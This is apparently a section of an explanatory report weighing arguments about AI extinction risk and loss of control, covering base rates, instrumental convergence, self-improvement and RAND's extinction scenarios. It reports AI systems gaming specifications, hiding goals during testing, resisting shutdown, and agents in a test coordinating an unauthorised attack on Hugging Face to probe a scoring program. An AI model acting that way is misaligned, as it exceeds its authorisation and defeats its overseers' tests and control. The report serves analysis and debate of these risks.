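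Alexander considered a better version of the argument, in which the coffee story might be meant to remind readers of many other needless panics, such as the one over violent video games. But he could also list dangers that people ignored for too long, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. To draw a conclusion about AI from such examples, someone would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubted that anyone had. Anyone who searches for a false alarm will find one, so finding it tells us almost nothing, but a false alarm drawn at random from a full list of past warnings would be slight evidence.

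Alexander admitted that his own side argues the same way. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could do it. Alexander had thought this was a good warning against calling superintelligence impossible. But it shows only that experts are sometimes wrong when they call something impossible, and they have been right about perpetual motion.

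One good reply to Alexander is that people should collect the full list of past cases and count them instead of giving up on the past. Another is that a single case can be informative if it resembles AI closely enough. A reader made this second point in a comment on Astral Codex Ten, adding that the choice of analogy can decide the answer. Someone who compares the war in Ukraine to the Second World War will want to stop Russia early, while someone who compares it to the First will fear escalation. Ehrlich's failed prediction, for example, is relevant to an AI forecast that extends a trend and assumes that nobody will adapt, but it has little bearing on a warning based on how agents behaved in a test.

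### Base rates and the choice of comparison

A *base rate* is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. People who do well in forecasting tournaments usually start with the base rate and then adjust it for what is special about the case. If 3 out of 100 similar bridges have collapsed, 3% is a sensible first estimate of the chance that a new one will collapse.

The estimate is harder when the event has never happened. An old formula, Laplace's rule of succession, gives the chance that the next trial will succeed after *s* successes in *n* trials:

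(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, after 50 failed predictions of the end of humanity, the next one has a 1/52 chance of coming true, or about 2%. After 1,000 it has about a 0.1% chance. The rule never gives zero, but it treats all predictions as equally credible. Adding a few hundred failed predictions by street preachers to the list would therefore make a physicist's warning look safer to ignore, even though the physicist's evidence hadn't changed.

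Statisticians call the group of cases that someone counts the *reference class*. AI belongs to several:

| If AI is like... | What the record suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier prophecies of the end | Almost no risk | Mixes scripture with evidence about machines |
| Earlier new technologies | Some serious harm but no extinction, and usually time to adapt | None of them could make plans of its own |
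| A more capable group meeting a less capable one | Severe risk to the weaker side | Assumes that AI will be more capable and have conflicting goals |

Brooks relies on the second comparison, arguing that new technologies spread much more slowly than people expect. The American military began putting GPS satellites into orbit in 1978 but first used the system in war in 1991. Many new factories still run on a type of controller introduced in 1968. He therefore expects people to gain experience with unpleasant, then annoying and then grumpy machines long before any machine could threaten humanity. His argument is persuasive for equipment that somebody has to buy and install, but Brooks himself says companies can release new software at almost no cost, sometimes hourly.

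Kissinger's question about the Incas belongs to the third comparison. The Incas lost their empire to the Spanish, and epidemics killed a large share of their people, but millions of their descendants are alive today. In this report's terms, the Incas suffered disempowerment and mass death, not extinction. They were also the same species as their conquerors. Encounters between different species have had varied outcomes. Humans have helped wipe out many large animals, while rats and dogs have flourished alongside people.

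No rule picks the correct class, so a careful forecaster might combine several. Suppose she gives 90% weight to new technologies, with an extinction risk of 0.1%, and 10% weight to unequal encounters, with a risk of 30%:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.09%

These numbers are invented, but almost all of the result comes from the second term, so more examples of harmless technologies would change it little. To lower the result much, a sceptic would have to show that AI shouldn't be classed with unequal encounters, or that such encounters rarely end in extinction.

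### What survivors can't observe

If humanity had gone extinct, nobody would be left to record that a prediction of it was correct. Anyone looking back will therefore find only failed predictions of extinction, even if humanity narrowly survived. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because some outcomes can't appear in the data.

Suppose humanity has lived through 20 dangerous episodes. If each carried a 10% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving them all was 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If each carried a 0.1% chance, it was about 98%. Survival is about eight times as likely under the lower figure, which would normally be good evidence for it. But anyone alive to do this calculation must find that humanity survived, whichever figure is right. If the calculation should account for this, the likelihood ratio is 1, and humanity's survival is no evidence for either figure over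 the other.

Philosophers dispute that last step. In one example, a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and they all miss. He could not have observed his own death, yet he would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival may still be some evidence that the dangers were small. The selection effect is a good reason to trust the clean record less, but not to ignore it or to conclude that the danger is high.

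It also applies to fewer failed predictions than people sometimes suppose, because plenty of people would have been alive to notice Ehrlich's famines or a collapse of the banks in 2000. The Washington Policy Center introduces its list with four predictions from 1970: a new ice age, mass deaths from air pollution, worldwide starvation and human extinction. Survivors could have confirmed the first three.

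We can also count smaller catastrophes and near misses. If many past episodes had carried a 10% chance of killing everyone, we would expect some to have killed half of humanity instead. No recorded disaster has done so, though the Black Death may have killed half the people in parts of Europe. Familiar dangers, such as natural epidemics, therefore probably didn't carry a high risk of extinction. The record for nuclear weapons is much shorter and includes several false alarms. Superintelligence has no record, because nobody had built such a system when people made these predictions.

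### The sceptics' record

If failed warnings count against people who fear AI, the same standard should apply to reassurances from people who don't. Brooks's predictions are unusually easy to check because he published them with dates on 1 January 2018 and promised to score himself every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judges that they held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic. He updated them in July in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

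| What Brooks wrote in 2017 or 2018 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Software that labels a photo of people playing Frisbee has no chance of saying whether a person can eat a Frisbee | Ordinary chatbots can label the photo and answer the question |
| The next big thing in AI will arrive between 2023 and 2027 | Large language models arrived on time, but he had no idea that they would be the next big thing |
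| A conversational agent with long-term memory will be in use by 2025 | Not achieved, in his view |
| No laboratory robot will find its way around almost any American home before 2026 | No demonstration yet |
| No AI with a continuous existence at the level of a mouse before 2030 | Still open |
| No robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048 | Still open |

The Frisbee remark was true of 2017 software, so it wasn't a failed forecast. But Brooks used it to argue that AI systems were "incredibly narrow", and they soon became much less narrow. He also called the success of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, "an isolated event". Within a few years, the same method produced a second leap with language models. Brooks had, however, warned that more such leaps might come, and he later wrote that ChatGPT and similar systems went "way past the old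 comparisons" that people had used to judge machines.

His predictions about robots have been much more accurate. He thought it ludicrous to claim that robots would take half of all jobs within 10 to 20 years, and in 2026 he still knew of no home robot that could handle both clutter and even a single step. He has founded several robot companies, so he knows the obstacles, but he also has a stake in how people judge rival designs.

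Ryan Calo, a law scholar at the University of Washington, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017) that nothing in AI research pointed the way towards modelling "even the intelligence of a lower mammal in full, let alone human intelligence". His main source was a 2015 Popular Science article, *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, which quotes AI researchers who thought dangerous systems were a long way off but doesn't discuss mammals. He also cited a computer scientist who had told him that robots were about as smart as insects.

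Calo's claim holds because of the words "in full". A mouse finds food, avoids cats, raises its young and keeps learning all its life, and no AI system in 2026 could do all of that. But the words "let alone" misled readers by suggesting that machines would have to match a mouse before they could rival people at anything important. Systems that couldn't do everything a mouse does were writing software and breaking into companies' computers. Comparing AI systems with animals is therefore a poor way to measure how dangerous they are.

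Calo also reported the view that warnings of an apocalypse came almost entirely from people who "lack work experience in the field", such as Musk, Hawking and Bostrom. The Irish Times (2017) had quoted a harsher version from his essay that August, which said they had "no formal training". Calo acknowledged exceptions, including Russell, but by 2023 the description was no longer accurate. Even Yoshua Bengio, who had complained of "fear-mongering" in *Popular Science*, signed the statement on extinction. Calo had accepted that he might be wrong, writing that only time could tell and that even a remote chance of extinction deserved some attention.

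These failed predictions weaken one reason for dismissing the danger, the belief that capable AI is so far away that experts would see it coming. Brooks had worked in the field for more than forty years and did not foresee language models five years ahead. But a system that can answer questions about Frisbees, or even break into a computer, does not necessarily have a reason to kill anyone or the means to kill everyone. Robots have progressed slowly, and as long as machines can't do most physical work, an AI that killed everyone would lose the people who keep its power stations and data centres running.

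## The argument that advanced AI could escape human control

An AI system that endangered humanity by its own actions, rather than as somebody's weapon, would need some reason to act against people. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worried that an AI would wipe out humanity as a side effect of using all available resources to reach its goal. He rejected the ideas that an AI would hate people or suddenly "wake up", and the usual argument that it might act against them doesn't involve either.

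Versions of the argument differ, but most of them need five premises:

1. People can build AI systems far more capable than themselves.
2. These systems will pursue goals over long periods.
3. Training may give them goals that nobody intended.
4. Most goals give a system a reason to gain resources and to keep people from switching it off.
5. People may then fail to correct it.

If all five are true, AI could disempower humanity. They don't establish whether an AI that had taken control would also kill everyone.

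Bostrom made the argument famous in *Superintelligence* (2014), which focuses on a single system that rapidly becomes far more intelligent than people. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, relies less on a sudden leap or a single dominant machine. He asks whether, by 2070, people will have built systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, military strategy and persuasion, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Many such systems might take control together. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares present the outcome in the title as certain. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, notes that Bostrom hedged most of his claims, whereas Yudkowsky called everyone's death "the obvious thing that would happen".

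Two of the premises use the word "may", so the argument shows only that people *could* lose control. Anyone who claims that they probably will has to defend stronger premises, and most of the objections are to those.

### Machines more capable than people

Carlsmith's case for the first premise starts from the limits of the brain, which has to fit inside a skull, runs on about 20 watts, and has neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second. A computer can fill a warehouse, and its processors can run two billion cycles a second. Faster parts alone don't make a better thinker, but it would be a strange coincidence if human brains were the best that physics allows.

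Some writers add that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds this argument suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Humans also owe their power to culture and technology. And humans can shape the machines they build, whereas chimpanzees had no control over how humans evolved.

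The objection that nobody is trying to build such a machine is out of date. In 2017, after Musk's speech to the governors, the philosopher Don Howard could still write that companies made AI for single tasks, such as driving, translating or playing Go, because customers wanted specialised tools. Now the same chatbot writes software, translates and discusses the law. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) also found a marked increase in the number of projects that explicitly aim at superintelligence, including one at Meta.

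Mind Matters' objection that human-level intelligence is tied to consciousness is more basic. The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument for this kind of view in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering written questions in Chinese by following a rule book for handling the symbols. People outside think the man understands Chinese, but he doesn't, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either. In 2014, he applied this argument to superintelligence in a review of Bostrom's book for the *New York Review of Books*. He accepted that a machine could fly planes or win at chess without being conscious. But he thought a machine without consciousness couldn't have real malice, and so couldn't want to destroy people.

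The loss-of-control argument depends only on what a system does. Even if Searle is right about the room, acting on its Chinese answers would have the same result as acting on a native speaker's. By Carlsmith's definition, a system plans if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world, and it could do that with or without feelings. Muehlhauser's version doesn't require malice either. The objection would succeed if no unconscious machine could ever *behave* as capably as a human scientist or general. That is possible, but Searle's room doesn't show it, because he stipulated that the man's answers were as good as a native speaker's.

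### Goals over long periods

A better objection is that a machine may be intelligent without pursuing anything. Gallow asks why a superintelligent system couldn't play chess, manage someone's finances and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of those things. He thinks this is a fair concern but sets it aside to examine the rest of the argument.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees that intelligence may not require goals but expects people to build systems that have them anyway. A language model on its own only produces text, but developers can put it inside a larger program in which a user states an objective, the model draws up a plan, and the program carries out the plan and adjusts it as results come in. Companies will pay for such an *agent* because it can replace human labour.

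Measurements support him. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a model fails half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, a model from 2023. By May, METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and it said its tests were unreliable beyond that length. This is strong evidence that AI systems can work through long plans. But people chose the tasks, and the systems stopped when they finished, which falls far short of keeping an aim for years across everything a system does.

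### Runaway self-improvement

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine that surpassed people at all such tasks could therefore design a better machine, which could design an even better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". If recursive self-improvement worked like this, only months might pass between the first system people struggled to control and one they could not control at all.

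Bostrom expressed the idea as a fraction:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the amount of skilled design work that goes into improving AI. *Recalcitrance* is the amount of such work that each further gain requires. Once AI systems do the design work themselves, optimisation power should rise with their intelligence. If the two rise in proportion, everything depends on recalcitrance:

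| Work needed for each further gain | How intelligence grows |
|---|---|
| Falls in proportion as intelligence rises | Faster and faster, with no limit in theory, within a finite time |
| Stays the same | Exponentially, doubling at regular intervals |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | By the same amount each year |

In Bostrom's example, intelligence grows faster than exponentially. It doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, contrasts this with exponential growth, where a quantity that doubles every two years, which is fast by most standards, takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

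Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, expects AI to become harder to improve because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved medicines in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Chipmakers had to spend far more to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip, because the productivity of their research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad thinks using AI systems as researchers wouldn't remove this difficulty, since it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them.

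Bottlenecks would slow growth too. If a company can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Power stations and chip factories take time to build, however clever their designer. Like Brooks, Thorstad warns against assuming that a curve will continue. In a famous model from 1960, which extrapolated past growth, the world's population became infinite in 2026.

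His weakest argument is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in ability, as in chess, Go and weather forecasting. He invited his opponents to name a measure of ability that had grown exponentially. A good candidate appeared a year later, when METR measured the length of tasks that AI can complete. Amadori and colleagues cite METR's 2025 finding that this length doubled every seven months, and METR's later figures showed faster growth since 2024. But task length is not the same as intelligence, and the companies were also spending much more on computers, so the trend doesn't show AI improving itself.

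The AI companies' own figures are more direct evidence. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it added to its software in May. In September, using its own models to make the ratings, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to step in during more than half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. In an independent study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering,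 but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI research, which gives the sceptics some limited support. Suppose Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their usual speed. Research would then go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). If Claude's share were 90%, research would go ten times as fast. Thorstad's reasoning about bottlenecks therefore implies little acceleration at present, but there could be much more if the human share becomes small. The figures support the claim that AI can take over much of the work of building AI, but they don't show that the process speeds itself up, let alone that it leads to superintelligence.

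*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to philosophers such as Thorstad, concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that self-improvement could still quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety. That seems about right. Carlsmith's argument still applies even if Thorstad is correct, since people could develop superhuman systems slowly, with human researchers doing much of the work. Slower progress would mainly give people more time to notice mistakes.

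### Goals that nobody intended

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, including a trivial one such as making paperclips. On this view, a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise or kind. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disagrees. In a 2024 interview quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), she said she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

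Even if that is true, it shows only that a superintelligent paperclip-maker is possible. Developers don't pick goals at random, so the argument is incomplete without a reason to think they will fail to give an AI the goals they want.

One reason advanced AI might escape human control is that people find it hard to say exactly what they want. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found he couldn't eat. In machine learning, developers reward a system for something they can measure, and the system may learn to score well without producing the result they wanted. One program was supposed to water tomatoes and lost points for every dry plant it could see, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this *specification gaming*, which means following instructions literally while defeating their purpose.

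A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys in a game. When they moved it to places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. During training, "get keys" and "open chests" had led to much the same behaviour, so the reward didn't distinguish between them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that modern AI makes such errors almost inevitable because companies *grow* their systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the output is good enough, and nobody can read the system's goals in the numbers. They compare this to evolution, which gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar supplies energy, but humans with that taste went on to invent sweeteners with no calories.

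Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that training will go slightly wrong but not that it will go catastrophically wrong. An AI that valued green tea a little too highly would have an unintended goal but would be harmless. The programs with the bucket and the keys were very simple and had no information about people. Language models are trained on vast amounts of human writing and can usually identify what an instruction is for. Stuart Russell once imagined a superintelligence that, asked to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and explained that its purpose would be to save lives.

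This is a good answer to the Midas story, in which the wish-granter follows the words and ignores everything else, but a weaker answer to the worry about what training instils. GPT-4o could identify what people would find acceptable, but a system that can identify a rule can still break it when doing so brings a higher score. Developers also need to know what a system does with real tools after hours of unsupervised work, and this test was a conversation about an imaginary plan.

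Advocates also argue that a system with unwanted goals would have a reason to hide them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats a system's awareness of whether it is still in training as one precondition of the danger, because a system that knows this could behave well only while people are testing it. Such concealment is possible, but if advocates treat bad behaviour in a test as evidence of bad goals, and good behaviour as evidence that the system is hiding them, no test result could count against the premise.

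### Why most goals might lead to power

Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It has no survival instinct, but it can't fetch the coffee if it is destroyed, so it has a reason to protect itself. Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* generalises this point. He argued that an intelligent agent, whatever its final goal, will probably also try to survive, keep its present goals, become more intelligent, develop better technology and acquire resources, because these help with almost any goal. Later writers summarised these aims as seeking power.

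Suppose a machine could bring about any of nine outcomes if it stays on, but only one other outcome if someone switches it off. If we know nothing about its goals, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to serve them best, so there is a nine in ten chance that the machine will do better by staying on. Alexander Turner and colleagues worked out a far more general result of this kind in 2021. However, the example assumes that staying on has no drawbacks, that the machine always succeeds and that its goals are chosen at random.

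Gallow tested how much of Bostrom's list still holds without some of those assumptions. He kept the random goals but took into account the drawbacks and risks of each choice. He writes that having a billion dollars would help him get what he wants, but he won't try to become a billionaire because of the time it would take and the risk of failing. A machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first, since that would delay the milk.

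Gallow found that agents with random goals would tend to make choices that leave less to chance, keep their present desires and allow more choices later. These tendencies can favour survival or power in a particular situation, but he found no general tendency towards survival, resources or self-improvement. He thinks the results at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* goes further than Gallow by arguing that a rational agent has no need to preserve its goals at all.

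Tarsney defends part of the instrumental convergence thesis. He describes each option by the outcomes, and chances of outcomes, that the agent could still reach after taking it. If one option leaves open everything that another does and more, it is at least as good for any goal. But with most real options, each leaves open some outcomes that the other doesn't. One path might give an AI money and another a laboratory, and which gives it more power depends on what it wants to do. In such cases the thesis yields no prediction. It is much more predictive for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, since that would let it reach almost any outcome. The thesis is therefore more informative about the powerful systems people fear than about the limited ones they can study now.

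The remaining dispute is about how strongly an advanced AI would seek power. Thorstad says that he wants money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, and that very few people would like to rule the world. Wanting some power is common, but it would lead to catastrophe only if an AI wanted power enough to disempower humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying every rival, perhaps because they also care a little about the people who live there. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to the idea that an intelligent agent would have one overriding goal. It argues that intelligence copes with an unpredictable world by balancing many values, so a superintelligence would have no reason to get rid of them. Even *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on the thesis, concedes that nobody knows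 how strong the tendency to seek power is.

Thorstad values other people's welfare, fairness and the law, so he doesn't rob banks. An AI with similar values would also hold back, but the premise about unintended goals casts doubt on whether training reliably produces such values. Having a variety of values would not be enough if concern for humans were not among them. Instrumental convergence is therefore a reason for alarm only if alignment fails, in which case it describes how the failure might grow from a nuisance into a struggle for control.

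### The attack on Hugging Face

Thorstad published that paper in June 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without authorisation between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

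This is strong evidence for the premise about long-term goals, because hundreds of agents coordinated their work on a difficult project over three days without human direction. It also supports the premise about unintended goals, since OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' abilities and they targeted the scoring system instead. This resembles what the tomato program did, except that these agents could have explained why it was wrong. Thorstad's expectation that a broad understanding of human aims makes models less likely to exploit a badly specified goal now looks too optimistic. Seymour's objection about the relaxed restrictions still has some force, because the same agents might have behaved better under normal conditions.

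The support for instrumental convergence is much weaker. The agents gained access and information as a means to something else, which is the pattern Bostrom described, but their goal was narrow. A student who breaks into an office to see how the examiners award marks has done something serious, but we wouldn't conclude that he wants to run the university. We would have evidence of a general drive for power only if agents sought resources or resisted shutdown across many unrelated tasks, including tasks where doing so didn't improve their score. The attack also doesn't show superintelligence, since human investigators could reconstruct what the agents had done.

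### Chances to intervene

Many critics accept some or all of this and reply that people would stop a dangerous system in time. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful and tamper-proof computer was "don't build one." Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips, so it would have reason to keep people alive until machines ran the whole economy. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if an AI was trying to kill them and would turn off the computers, though he has since become more worried, mainly about misuse.

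Swoboda and colleagues combine these replies into one argument. Before AI could threaten humanity, people would have to build a superintelligence, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the economy, give it access to weapons and lose the ability to shut it down. People could refuse at each of these checkpoints. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would help much, because a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion. It might make money on the financial markets or deceive people into helping it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the fallout is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup.

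Brooks calls reasoning like this "imagining magic", one of the seven mistakes in his 2017 essay. Isaac Newton could not have guessed the limits of an iPhone, and people who imagine a technology far beyond their own can't name its limits either. They can answer every objection by saying that the machine would be clever enough to get round it. Swoboda and colleagues come close to doing this. An AI that is better than people at persuasion may still be unable to persuade everyone, and a brilliant plan can still fail because the AI lacks a factory or has bad luck.

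The argument requires only that an AI, even one with limits, can outdo the particular people trying to stop it in the time they have. A chess program can't save a hopeless position, yet it beats every human player from an equal start. A contest between people and AI might not start equal, because people would begin with control of the power supply, the factories and the law. But they might hand over much of that control voluntarily, because automation is profitable.

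Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), computer scientists at Princeton, give the most developed reason to expect enough time to respond to AI's risks in *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they think people should treat it as a tool they can control, not as a new species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products, and the slower process in which people adopt the products and change how they work. A model may score well on tests years before hospitals or banks depend on it, and people can use those years to discover faults and write rules.

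History mostly supports this description of how technologies spread. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens rightly objects that AI could have a gradual impact and still be unlike earlier technologies. The Hugging Face attack shows another gap in the argument, because the agents did their damage during a test, before any customer had adopted them. Slow adoption by hospitals protects patients from a faulty product, but it doesn't slow an AI company that uses its newest models in its own research.

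The response to the attack is mixed evidence for the premise that people may fail to correct an AI system. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. People regained control, as Schmidt would have predicted, but they acted late, and the systems were far short of superintelligence.

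In September OpenAI shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. That gives some support to the premise about unintended behaviour, although a system can overstep a limit because of a misunderstanding as easily as because of a goal of its own. OpenAI's decision counts against the premise that people will fail to intervene, because the company gave up a product launch during intense competition. Its staff could intervene because their tests exposed the problem, and OpenAI can still run the model inside the company.

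## From loss of control to extinction

Losing control of a powerful AI system would not necessarily kill everyone. RAND, an American research institute, has studied loss of control and extinction separately. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* covers losses of control with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences", which include disasters far smaller than extinction. A writer at Talking Points Memo imagined a rogue system that takes over the electricity grid in the Pacific Northwest and locks people out. He expected people to regain control of the grid eventually, but still called the event catastrophic.

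In many warnings, loss of control and extinction are a single event. A contributor to a study of human resilience wrote in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) that humanity "could be completely disempowered and go extinct". Nate Soares, by contrast, made clear that he meant extinction. "It really is about literally everyone on the planet dying," he said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, and he considers this the most likely result of building superintelligence.

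Mass death can happen without disempowerment, as it did in the Black Death, and Musk's "immortal dictator" could disempower people without killing many of them. To argue that AI could cause extinction, someone who has shown that it could kill a billion people or take control of governments still has to explain how the last few thousand people would die.

### Why some people would probably survive

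About 8.3 billion people are alive, so a disaster can kill nearly everyone and still leave a large population.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 12%, roughly Gates's "billion deaths" | 7.3 billion |
| 99% | 83 million |
| 99.99% | 830,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 |

Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led RAND's study of extinction, thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Even the 8,300 survivors in the last row might then be enough, provided they could find one another. They would be in much greater danger scattered across the world in groups of twenty than living in one town, because a bad winter or a shortage of partners could wipe out each group.

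Isolation can also save people. In the influenza pandemic of 1918, the governor of American Samoa kept ships and their passengers away, and the territory recorded no deaths from the disease. In nearby Western Samoa, the authorities let an infected ship dock, and about a fifth of the population died. Some islands, polar stations and remote villages would have a similar chance of escaping a future pandemic, and many more communities would cut themselves off once they understood the danger.

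These facts explain why familiar disasters are unlikely to kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review of possible causes, concludes that extinction would require events that have been very rare or have never happened. An attack by a superintelligence has never happened, so past plagues and famines are a poor guide to it.

### RAND's three scenarios

Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. They began as sceptics, with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They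 did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

The team then examined how an AI might use three existing dangers: nuclear weapons, disease and changes to the climate. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls the exercise a wargame, but the researchers describe it as scenario analysis, in which they reasoned through each case on paper.

They considered three ways in which AI could lead to nuclear war. A government might deliberately give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical signals, or it might gain unauthorised control of the weapons. They found that none of these routes led to extinction. Even if an AI could fire all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries, it could not target everyone directly. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that ended the age of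 the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Vermeer expects that some people would survive and might rebuild. The finding depends on the size of today's arsenals, so a large build-up would be a reason to reassess it.

The researchers were less reassured about disease. They judged that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI might spread the pathogens around the world quickly. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, because the AI would have to reach them or kill them some other way. They could not determine whether engineered pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

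The third scenario, deliberate climate alteration, came closest to refuting the team's hypothesis. They thought ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. Vermeer estimates that releasing a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat", but said it was unclear what AI would contribute.

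The quantity is also a reason for doubt. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that about 13,000 extra tonnes of a banned refrigerant were being released each year, and other researchers later traced much of it to eastern China. An AI that released 300 million tonnes over thirty years would emit 10 million tonnes a year, more than 700 times as much. It could store the gas and release it all at once, but somebody would have to build and supply the factories and tanks without asking what they were for. Any AI able to arrange that would already have enormous influence over the world's industry.

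From the three scenarios, Vermeer and his colleagues derived four things an AI would need:

1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it was doing.
4. The ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

They concluded that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of the four. They also thought someone might create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

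People have since cited the study as more reassuring than it is. According to the Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), the researchers said that extinction threats could not be ruled out but "thought they probably should be". That is the columnist's interpretation. Of the team's three scenarios, one failed, one remained undecided and one looked physically possible. The study is good evidence that extinction would be very difficult to bring about, but it doesn't estimate the probability that an AI would manage it. It covers only three methods, so it can't settle whether another technology would work.

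### The objections of Marcus and Prasad

Two days after Coxon's thread, and after the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper had interviewed Coxon, Marcus (2026) argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that nobody had explained this last step. Even if superintelligent machines wanted to take over and people could not unplug them, someone would still have to show how this led to "the complete annihilation of the human species". He had never seen anyone who predicts doom do so "with nuance and sophistication". He thinks the best attempt is in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but he finds that part of it weak and unconvincing. He also complains that people who predict doom know nothing about how wars work, although they are in effect predicting a war between humans and machines.

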